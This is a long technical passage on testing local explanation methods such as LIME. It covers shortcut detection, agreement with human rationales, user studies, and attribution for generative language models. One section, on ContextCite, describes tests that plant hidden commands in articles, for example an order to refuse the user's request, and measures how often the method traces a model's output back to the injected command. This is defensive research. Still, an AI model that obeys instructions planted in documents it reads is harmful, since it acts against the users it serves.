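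The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another token is also in the text. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The table shows the share of planted tokens that LIME ranked at the top for BERT, using 3,000 altered copies and BERT's unknown-word token as the placeholder.

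| Shortcut | SST-2 sentences | IMDB reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Token that needs a second token | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

LIME is very good at finding a single decisive word and clearly worse at finding pairs. A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other scores 0.5, so 0.59 is poor. Using only 100 copies also lowered the score for ordered pairs in IMDB reviews from 0.71 to 0.44, and deleting words gave worse results on average than inserting a placeholder.

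No method scored best on every test. The L2 gradient scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on all nine BERT tests, but only about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts with an LSTM. A planted-word test therefore has to use the same type of model as the one in question, and a shortcut of similar complexity. Bastings and colleagues also ran each test on a single trained model, so small differences between settings may not replicate.

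Natural shortcuts are messier than planted ones, and some overlap with the evidence people use. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB make little use of the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), one attribution method gives the token "10" a score of 0.869 in a negative review that ends with "Rating: 4/10". A reader might mark the rating too, and the explanation would then match hers even if the classifier couldn't correctly classify a review without a rating.

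We can draw even firmer conclusions from models with known rules, such as small decision trees, but we learn little about BERT from them. For an ordinary trained network, the remaining option is to edit the input and see how the output changes, without using the surrogate.

In the invented review, the classifier's probability of "negative" was 0.88. Suppose an experimenter replaces the reader's marked words with neutral ones, so that the plot "is set in Ohio" and the ending "lasts ten minutes". If the probability drops to 0.30, the classifier was using those words or something closely tied to them, and a surrogate that ranked them low was wrong. If it drops only to 0.85, the classifier has enough other evidence, and an accurate surrogate may have low agreement with the reader.

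The second result needs a follow-up, because the classifier might use both the marked words and an unmarked cue that is sufficient by itself. The experimenter should therefore edit the suspected cue alone, and then both together. Fluent edits avoid the broken sentences that deletion tests produce, but they can introduce new evidence. Changing "drags" to "soars" shows that the classifier responds to praise, but it doesn't show whether the classifier had relied on "drags".

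### Two inferences from published scores

Mersha and colleagues attribute LIME's near-perfect scores for agreement with people to the way it isolates the influence of specific words in each prediction. Their comparison can't establish this, because LIME differs from the other methods in much more than locality.

A better experiment would vary only the locality. It would keep the same classifiers, texts and expert rankings, and run LIME with neighbourhoods ranging from copies missing one or two words to all masked copies weighted equally. The narrow neighbourhoods would need enough copies to keep the fits stable. The experiment would score each run under both the exact-position rule and standard average precision. If locality is the reason, agreement should fall as the neighbourhood widens, under both rules and for most of the classifiers. A fall under only the exact-position rule would point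 to the metric, while if agreement fell for just one classifier, that would point to the model.

LIME's agreement on IMDB reviews rose from the smallest network to the largest, while agreement for layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.643 to 0.198. The networks, reviews and scoring rule were the same for both methods. If both methods had described the networks accurately, and larger networks used more human-like evidence, both scores should have risen. At least one of the methods, or the scoring, must be misleading about that trend.

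Heyen and colleagues found that agreement stayed flat across four sizes of DeBERTaV3 while accuracy rose. They take this as a sign of some misalignment between LIME's explanations and the models' internal processes. Their inference assumes that a more accurate model relies more on the words people mark.

It need not. An average e-SNLI pair has 27 tokens, of which annotators mark about five, and LIME's list in this study also has about five. If two tokens are on both lists, the IoU is 2/8, or 0.25, close to what the study found at every size. Several stories would produce that number for the largest model:

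- It uses the same two marked words as the smallest model, and gains accuracy by combining them better. Word weights don't show the combination.
- It uses different words, some of them cues that annotators skipped. Bastings and colleagues mention one such cue, the tendency of these classifiers to over-rely on negation when predicting contradictions.
- It uses all five marked words, but LIME finds only two.

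Only the last of these is a failure of LIME to find the right words, and the deletion results in the same study are some evidence against it. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after deleting LIME's top words, rose from 0.726 to 0.778 on e-SNLI and from 0.304 to 0.391 on CoS-E. Heyen and colleagues noticed the conflict and suspect that the deletion measure is flawed, because removing words from a neutral pair often leaves another neutral pair. Larger models may also be more confident, which leaves the probability more room to fall. A more decisive test would be to plant the same shortcut in models of all four sizes. If LIME found it equally often in each, the case that LIME misdescribes larger models would be much weaker.

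### Training the classifier on human reasons

Instead of only measuring agreement, researchers can try to raise it by teaching the classifier to use the words people mark. Resck and colleagues do this with an extra training goal. The classifier sees only the marked words of a text, and has to give the correct label a higher score for them than for random selections of words from the same text. The total loss is

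L = w₁ × (classification loss) + w₂ × (rationale loss), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Increasing w₂ emphasizes the human reasons more but may reduce accuracy. The researchers trained classifiers with different weights and chose one per dataset that seemed a good compromise. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between these classifiers and those trained in the usual way. Agreement is the precision-recall AUC of LIME's weights against the highlights.

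| Classifier | HateXplain: accuracy | HateXplain: agreement | Movie Reviews: accuracy | Movie Reviews: agreement | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.09 | +1.32 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.28 | +0.39 | +0.37 | +0.64 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.56 | +0.85 | +0.24 | +0.40 |

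Most of the gains are small, and the largest came with a drop in accuracy of more than nine points. The researchers also picked the classifiers by eye from plots of test results, which probably makes the figures look slightly better than they should. On HateXplain, many of DistilBERT's explanations already matched the highlights perfectly, and agreement rose by 3.3 points among the rest.

The gains may be small partly because Resck and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the language models. The measured gain also depends on the explainer. For a larger network, BERT-Large, the same retraining on HateXplain raised agreement by 2.5 points when measured with LIME and by 8.8 when measured with SHAP.

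It is unclear whether the classifiers came to rely on the marked words. Sufficiency improved by 0.25 for DistilBERT on HateXplain, so the top words alone went further toward reproducing the full prediction. I give this little weight, because the new training had shown the classifier short fragments and rewarded it for classifying them confidently. Comprehensiveness fell slightly, by 0.03.

The retrained DistilBERT scored 0.47 points higher than the original on HatEval, a separate collection of hateful tweets, even though it scored 0.8 points lower on HateXplain. Another version gained 1.32 points on HatEval and lost 3.64 on HateXplain. We would expect this if human reasons carry over to new data better than shortcuts do, but the effect is small and comes from one pair of datasets.

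Resck and colleagues' loss contains no explanation scores, so training doesn't directly reward the classifier for LIME explanations that score well. The later paper *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* is less careful, because it trains one attention head of BERT to match the human highlights and then presents that head's attention as the explanation. Compared with attention in an ordinary BERT, IoU-F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.130 to 0.539, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 70%. But comprehensiveness was 0.417, against 0.447 for the ordinary BERT, and the precision-recall AUC was also slightly lower. The head's attention matched the words people mark more closely, but there was no sign that the classifier relied on those words any more than before.

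*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* tests its classifier with explanation methods that were not used in training. The classifier, based on RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), has a separate output that learns to predict the highlights, while another part of the training discourages it from encoding which group a post targets. The researchers then measured agreement with the highlights using integrated gradients and SHAP, and found improvements with both. This is better evidence that the classifier changed than an improvement in scores it was trained to produce, although it could in principle learn to predict highlights and still ignore them when choosing a label.

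Changing how LIME alters the text doesn't change the classifier's output for any text, so any resulting change in agreement with human reasoning comes from the explainer. When LIME-LLM raises agreement by writing fluent replacements, the classifier hasn't become more human-like. Retraining, by contrast, can change the classifier's output for any text, and with it the evidence the classifier uses.

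*Double Trouble* (2021) tested a similar change, using BERT to replace the words that LIME would otherwise delete. This improved LIME consistently on tests that remove the top-ranked words and retrain the classifier, but not in comparisons with human annotations. The paper also identified a flaw in a related method that replaces one word at a time with BERT's predictions. A highly predictable word gets a weight near zero, even if the classifier relies on it heavily, because BERT tends to put the same word back.

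## Testing whether people can use the explanations

Researchers can compute an explanation's overlap with a person's highlights without anyone reading the explanation, so the score can't show whether the explanation taught anyone about the classifier. For example, the accurate explanation of the "zorp" classifier scored zero on overlap, but anyone who read it could have predicted the classifier's output for other reviews.

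To find out what people learn from explanations, researchers have to give them the explanations and a task. They ask people to predict a model's outputs, spot a faulty model, or make decisions with a model's help. The results mean little without a comparison in which people get everything except the explanations.

### Predicting the model's output

Simulation tests, in which people predict a model's output, can easily reveal the answer. LIME's output includes an estimate of the model's probability, so people who see the explanation for an input can read off the model's prediction for it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction. In their own forward and counterfactual tests, people predict outputs only for new or edited inputs, which the explanations don't cover.

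People can also score well by guessing the true label. The text classifier in this study was right about 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample, a person who gave the true label for every review would match about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which lowers the score for this strategy to 50%. They also required an answer for every input, because otherwise a method whose rules cover only a few inputs could look better than it is.

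In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples that showed the true label and the model's prediction. They then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and census records.

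Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs for the reviews and 70.7% for the census records. The table shows the change in accuracy afterwards in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for both tests combined.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (±9.58) | +11.25 (±8.83) |
| Anchors | +1.71 (±9.43) | +5.01 (±8.58) |
| Most similar known case | +3.68 (±9.67) | +1.68 (±10.07) |
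| Small edits that flip the prediction | −1.93 (±13.25) | +5.27 (±10.08) |
| All four combined | +3.80 (±11.09) | +0.33 (±10.30) |

The only clear improvement came from LIME on census records, with a p-value of 0.014. But the table contains ten comparisons, and if no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this extreme would turn up about 13% of the time. For text, the interval for LIME runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so LIME could be useless or moderately helpful there.

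Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, but people also got a second look at the learning examples. Having a group repeat the test without explanations would have separated the two effects. The extra practice probably didn't help much, since most of the changes are close to zero.

One item shows how LIME can fail. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and people had to predict its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". LIME gave five words weights smaller than 0.04, on top of a base value of 0.91, which implies that the classifier would stay confident even if all five words were removed. But the classifier labeled the edited sentence, which changed three of them, negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw explanations from the various methods.

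People's ratings of the explanations poorly predicted how useful the explanations were. LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, 4.78 out of 7 for text and 5.36 for census records, although it had no clear effect on people's accuracy with text. In the counterfactual test on text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

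A person may also fail to predict the model because the explanation is inaccurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated classifier whose rule was known. Each input was a wavy line with a hidden peak or valley that determined its class. A coloured band showed people where to look, but they still had to identify the shape. The researchers shifted the band so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch, and each person saw only one version.

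| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%, so an explanation that was 70% correct was nearly worthless. The comparison between explanations that were 85% and 100% correct was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, some people stayed near chance, while others did very well. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so ratings are least informative when explanations contain errors and users most need a warning.

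These percentages measure the position of a band, so they don't translate into an R squared for LIME. The bands were also artificial, and the study had no group without them. Still, the result suggests that moderate errors in a surrogate could remove most of its value to a reader, particularly one with no other knowledge to rely on.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use models instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second network, with the same architecture as the first, to imitate its predictions using explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models used explanations to judge whether an edit would raise an output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% when a written narrative was added, a difference that could easily be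 due to chance. Always answering "higher" would have been right 47% of the time.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can bypass explanations. For example, a language model can predict a sentiment classifier's label from the review alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes the safer approach of running Hase and Bansal's two-round design with both human users and language models.

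### Spotting a faulty model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could choose the better of two classifiers that tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on words such as "Posting". They trained the other after removing many of the words that wouldn't generalise.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
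| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning judged which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Anyone who relied on test accuracy, the usual measure, would choose the wrong one. The workers instead saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation.

The experiment had four settings with 100 people in each. The explanations came from LIME or from the simpler procedure that removes the most influential words one by one. The posts were either random or came from a method called submodular pick, which tries to show as many important words as possible. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in explanation i, the word's importance is

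Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Submodular pick adds posts one at a time, always choosing the one whose explanation contributes the most total importance from words not yet shown. People did well in all four settings, and best with LIME and submodular pick.

The experiment shows that LIME worked better than the simpler procedure. Because all 400 people saw explanations of some kind, it doesn't show how much better they did than they would have with the posts alone. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants missed the problems in this dataset even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes, which is indirect evidence that the explanations helped.

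In a follow-up experiment, crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words in its explanations for deletion. Ten people each produced a new classifier, five others worked on each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. The three rounds took about 11 minutes per classifier and removed 200 words on average when submodular pick chose the posts. Accuracy on the new web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed.

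The husky and wolf experiment tested whether people could work out what was wrong with a single model. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

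| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned the snow only in the second round, which is too many to attribute to chance. But the students saw the same photographs twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations. Asking them again whether they trusted the classifier may also have hinted that they shouldn't. Testing a control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have measured both effects. The increase in mentions of snow is the more convincing result, because the explanations showed the snow directly.

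The loss of trust is harder to interpret because the experiment included no good classifier. Someone who distrusted every model after seeing its explanations would have passed. A fuller test would mix good and faulty models and count how often people wrongly distrust the good ones as well as how often they detect the faulty ones.

LIME did much worse when the fault was less obvious. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine methods on product reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers, using a good network and a worse one for each collection. The worse network for reviews was stopped too early in training, and the one for abstracts was trained on only a few narrow topics. People saw a text that both networks put in the same class, with each network's top three pieces of evidence highlighted, and chose the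 network that seemed more reasonable.

The researchers set two other tasks. In one, people saw only the top evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the class. In the other, they saw an uncertain prediction with evidence for and against it, and guessed the text's true class. Across all tasks, 367 crowd workers judged the reviews and 121 students and graduates judged the abstracts. Right answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and wrong answers scored -1 or -0.5. As a control, the researchers highlighted random words.

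| Task | Reviews, LIME | Reviews, random words | Abstracts, LIME | Abstracts, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better network | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Guess the predicted class from the evidence | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Guess the true class of an uncertain text | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

LIME was the best of the nine methods at pointing to the predicted class, but its explanations didn't reveal which network was worse. The result probably differs from the newsgroup experiment's because the models had different types of fault. The word "posting" is plainly irrelevant to religion, whereas a poorly trained sentiment network may still use words that sound like opinions. People in the newsgroup experiment also compared explanations of six posts before choosing, instead of judging one text at a time.

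LIME's high score for justifying predictions has a drawback, because the words LIME selected led people to the wrong class nearly as reliably as to the right one. The network had misclassified half the texts in that task, and LIME scored 0.64 on those in both collections.

For uncertain predictions, LIME averaged 0.50 on reviews the network got right and −0.45 on those it got wrong. Random words averaged almost the same, at 0.53 and −0.43. People could see the predicted class in this task, and they seem to have followed it regardless of the evidence. One reviewer wrote that the handles "didn't fit comfortably", and LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence that the review was positive. Without the surrounding words, a reader could not tell that it came from a complaint.

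### Making better decisions with a model's help

Many studies report that people decide more accurately when a model explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual comparison, between people with the model's help and people working alone, is too easy a test. In the earlier studies they list, the model alone did better than people with its help. In one of these, people predicted the risk of hypoxemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen in the blood. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the explained predictions, but the model alone scored 0.81, so they would have done better by always following it.

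Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that people and the model could correct each other's mistakes. They also compared explanations with showing only the model's recommendation and confidence. They recruited 1,626 people to work on beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school admission test, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words behind the recommendation. People earned bonuses for beating the model, so they couldn't earn the most by copying it.

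On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Seeing the model's recommendation and confidence clearly helped people, raising their accuracy to 89%. When they also saw LIME's highlights, their accuracy was 88%. The highlights' effect was too small to separate from chance on this task and on the other two.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more willing to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy therefore rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, which is why the average hardly changed. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could solve those items unaided, so the model's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them wary of its advice.

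An explanation can look more human and please people without helping them make better decisions. In some conditions of this study, a researcher, rather than LIME, picked the phrases to highlight. Replacing LIME's highlights with these didn't significantly improve decisions on either set of reviews. Yet on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-chosen phrases found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

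Experts can over-trust explanations too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a generalised additive model, a type of model whose parts can be plotted directly. The researchers had built common problems into the census data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only 4 of the 11 noticed this problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

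Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, and showed about half of them nonsensical charts in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they rated the explanations as equally reasonable and the model as equally ready for use. The study didn't include LIME, but people are likely to read a bar chart of LIME's weights in the same way.

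*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result in a larger test with 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers. The analysts judged cases with no explanation or with one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in a missing feature. Across 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision with an explanation were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without one, with enough uncertainty that a modest benefit remains possible.

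Three of the eight versions still raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half. Standard measures of explanation quality, including a deletion test, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or which would make them confident. One of the five datasets concerned maternal health, but the professionals in the study were fraud reviewers, so it is weak evidence about doctors.

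One response to over-trust is to show users that explanations disagree. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays LIME, two versions of SHAP and the model's own decision rules side by side. Three specialists who tried the system said it helped them avoid trusting predictions too much. That is the opinion of three people, and Hase and Bansal's ratings are a reason to measure the effect on decisions as well.

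### How people read an explanation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a theory of what happens in the reader's mind. They suggest that people start by expecting a model to decide as they would. When an explanation arrives, people compare it with the ones they would give for each possible label, and shift toward the label whose explanation it resembles most. In symbols, for an input x, a label c and an explanation e,

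P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp[−λ(1 − s)]

P(c | x) is how strongly the reader expected label c beforehand. The similarity s between the explanation and the reader's own explanation for c ranges from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly support for c falls as s decreases.

The theory concerned images, but here is how it would work for the text review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the classifier labeled positive. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the classifier labeled it negative. She would cite "sucks" as the reason for a negative label, and "funny" and "moment" for a positive one. If the explanation highlights "funny" and "moment" equally, its similarity is 0 to her negative explanation and 1 to her positive one. With λ = 3, her odds for "negative" fall from 9 to 9 × e⁻³, or about 0.45, so she now thinks there is a 69% chance that the label was positive.

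An explanation that differs from what the reader expects can be useful when the model is wrong, but it can also lead the reader to reject a correct prediction that the model made for strange reasons.

Yang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict an image classifier's labels. They used 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. For each photograph, people chose which of two labels the classifier had given. One group of 41 saw no explanations, and another group of 46 saw explanations that highlighted regions of the photograph. Two other groups marked the regions that mattered for each label, which showed how people would explain the labels themselves. Without explanations, people expected the classifier to give the correct label 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about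 3 points when it was right.

The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy. Part of that correlation comes from what people believed before seeing any explanation, which the formula takes from the first group's answers, but the comparison step significantly improved the predictions over those prior beliefs alone. A weakness is that the two drawing groups got different instructions. One group outlined the object named by the true label, while the other marked what they believed "the robot" had looked at.

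Ordinary agreement scores compare an explanation with one set of human reasons, usually those for the correct label. If the theory is right, readers also compare it with their reasons for the other label, so an explanation that overlaps modestly with the first set can still be informative if it overlaps even less with the second. Testing this for LIME on text would require people to highlight the reasons for both labels in each review.

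The theory also doesn't easily explain how people notice shortcuts. A person would normally point to the animal to explain either "wolf" or "husky". An explanation that highlights snow resembles neither of those explanations, so under the formula it shouldn't change which label she expects unless she already suspects the snow. Yet nearly all of Ribeiro and colleagues' students named the snow after seeing ten photographs with explanations. They may have learned a rule by noticing what the explanations had in common, which the formula can't represent because it treats each image separately.

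## Applying local surrogates to models that write text

In those tests, the surrogate explained a label or an estimate, so it always had a single number to fit. A language model answers a question with a passage, so a researcher must first choose a number to represent the passage, and that choice affects what the surrogate's weights mean.

In a hypothetical example, a user gives a language model twenty sentences about architects and asks, "Where was the designer of the Harlow library born?" One sentence says that Ana Ruiz designed the library, and another says that Ruiz was born in Porto. The model answers "Porto". A surrogate method can delete some of the sentences and record the probability the model now assigns to its original answer. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Alternatively, the method can have the model generate a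 new answer and measure how similar it is to the old one. This requires only the model's text output, but the model has to generate an answer for every altered copy of the input, and random changes in wording add noise.

Long prompts make every query slower and more expensive. LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model processing a whole article. Most of the methods below therefore use far fewer copies, and several use sentences instead of words as units.

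### ContextCite, step by step

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain an answer by estimating how much each sentence of the supplied text contributed to it. The method has five steps:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Draw 32 or more random masks, each of which keeps every sentence with probability one half.
3. For each mask v, delete the masked sentences and compute f(v), the probability that the model would write its original answer. The model doesn't write anything new. It only supplies the probability of each token of the old answer, and f(v) is the product of these.
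4. Convert the probability to log-odds, g(v) = ln[f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
5. Fit a linear model to the log-odds with Lasso.

The last step chooses the weights w and the base value b that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where n is the number of masks, wⱼ is the weight of sentence j, and λ is 0.01 in the published tests.

Log-odds matter because long answers have tiny probabilities. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. Deleting a vital sentence could make the answer ten times less likely. Its probability would then fall by less than 0.005, but its log-odds would fall by about 2.3.

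Lasso makes it possible to use so few masks. In one example, the text had 98 sentences, and ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 outputs. Lasso can find a good solution if most of the weights are zero, and here only two sentences mattered much. In theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to individual tokens.

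ContextCite has no proximity kernel, so it gives a typical masked copy of the text, with half its sentences missing, the same weight as one missing a single sentence. The surrogate is local only in that it concerns one text and one answer. Equal weighting worked better than KernelSHAP's weighting in a direct comparison, especially with few masked copies.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of several question-answering and summarisation datasets, using Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. They deleted the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the weights correctly ranked random deletions by their effect. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, which deletes each sentence in turn. Leave-one-out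 would need about 166 queries for the average Wikipedia article in one of the datasets. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

A test with planted instructions came closer to having a known right answer. The researchers used articles containing a hidden command, such as an order to refuse the user's request, and checked whether ContextCite ranked the command first. It did so for 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the command first in 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, with about 20 examples of each. The paper's main text reports more than 95% for both kinds of attack, higher than either Phi-3-mini result.

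ContextCite was arguably right in one of the cases counted as failures. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal not to the planted command but to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the command, so the sentence was probably a real cause of the refusal.

### What other methods fit, and at what cost

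*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen, which works with or without access to the model's probabilities. With them, it fits the average log-probability per token of the original answer. Without them, it compares the original answer with the answer to the altered input, for instance by using another language model to score their similarity. MExGen first gives weights to sentences, then divides the most important ones into phrases or words and gives weights to those.

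Its version of LIME, C-LIME, alters only a few units at a time. The number of altered copies is proportional to the number of units, so at ten copies per unit, a text of 40 sentences needs 400 queries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the top-ranked tokens and measured how far the output score fell. For one summarisation model, C-LIME scored 14.7, Partition SHAP 10.7 and leave-one-out 14.1. Leave-one-out fits no regression, so most of C-LIME's advantage over Partition SHAP could be had without fitting one. For the larger Flan-UL2 on another dataset, the scores were 31.7, 30.7 and 28.3 in the same order, so fitting the surrogate helped more there.

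gSMILE, from Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, gives a weight to each word of the prompt. It has the model answer every altered prompt and fits the distance in meaning between the new answer and the original. A distance can't fall below zero, which limits what the weights can show. If a misleading sentence made "Porto" less likely, deleting it would raise the probability of "Porto", and ContextCite could give the sentence a negative weight. The answer would still be "Porto", however, so gSMILE would find no change.

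*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids repeated queries to a closed model by using a second model. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini writes the answer once. Qwen-8B, a smaller open model, then computes the probabilities of that answer as words or sentences are removed from the prompt, and the surrogate is fitted to the changes in those probabilities.

The weights therefore describe Qwen-8B's response to gpt-4o-mini's answer. They describe gpt-4o-mini only if both models rely on the same parts of the prompt. If gpt-4o-mini produced Ruiz's birthplace from its training data but Qwen-8B needed the text to produce it, RoPE-LIME would rank the birthplace sentence highly even though gpt-4o-mini didn't need it. Picov and Goru conclude that faithful explanations don't require repeated queries to the closed model, but their tests only compare the weights with human labels, and that comparison can't establish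 this. They could check by deleting the top-ranked sentences and querying gpt-4o-mini again.

| Method | Units | Quantity fitted | Queries to the model being explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | usually sentences | log-odds of the original answer | 32 to 256 |
| MExGen (C-LIME) | sentences, then phrases or words | log-probability of the original answer, or similarity between answers | proportional to the number of units |
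| gSMILE | words | distance between answers | 32 to 1,024, each with a new answer |
| RoPE-LIME | words or sentences | change in a second model's probabilities for the original answer | 1 |

### When sentences only work together

Answering the Porto question requires two sentences together, a dependence that a linear surrogate represents badly. Suppose the log-odds of "Porto" are +3 when both sentences are present and −3 otherwise. With all masks weighted equally and no Lasso penalty, each sentence gets a weight of 3. The surrogate has an R squared of 0.67 and predicts that deleting either sentence lowers the log-odds by 3, but the actual drop is 6.

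The fit gets worse as an answer depends on more sentences. If it needs all m of them, the best linear surrogate has

R² = m / (2ᵐ − 1)

which is 0.43 for three sentences and 0.16 for five. The formula also holds if any one of m sentences is enough, as when several articles report the same fact. Deleting one of them then changes nothing, but the surrogate still gives each a positive weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that ContextCite would struggle with such repetition, and they too recommend checking the fit on fresh masks.

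Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, add terms for combinations of units. In their notation, the Porto example is

g = −1.5 − 1.5·(−1)ᵃ − 1.5·(−1)ᵇ + 1.5·(−1)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

where a and b are 1 if the corresponding sentence is present and 0 if not. A linear surrogate can reproduce everything except the last term. Finding such terms is difficult because 100 sentences form 161,700 groups of three. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the important combinations without trying them all.

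The researchers measured how well SPEX and LIME predicted each model's outputs on 10,000 random masks per text. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one document, and DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions from both datasets, and a small classifier labeled the film reviews.

| Text | Units | R², LIME | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
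| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |

LIME did worst on the question-answering tasks, which require combining facts, and much better on short film reviews. Its R squared of 0.38 on short HotpotQA texts is close to the 0.43 expected when an answer depends on three sentences together. SPEX's lead shrank on longer texts, where its fit was also far from perfect.

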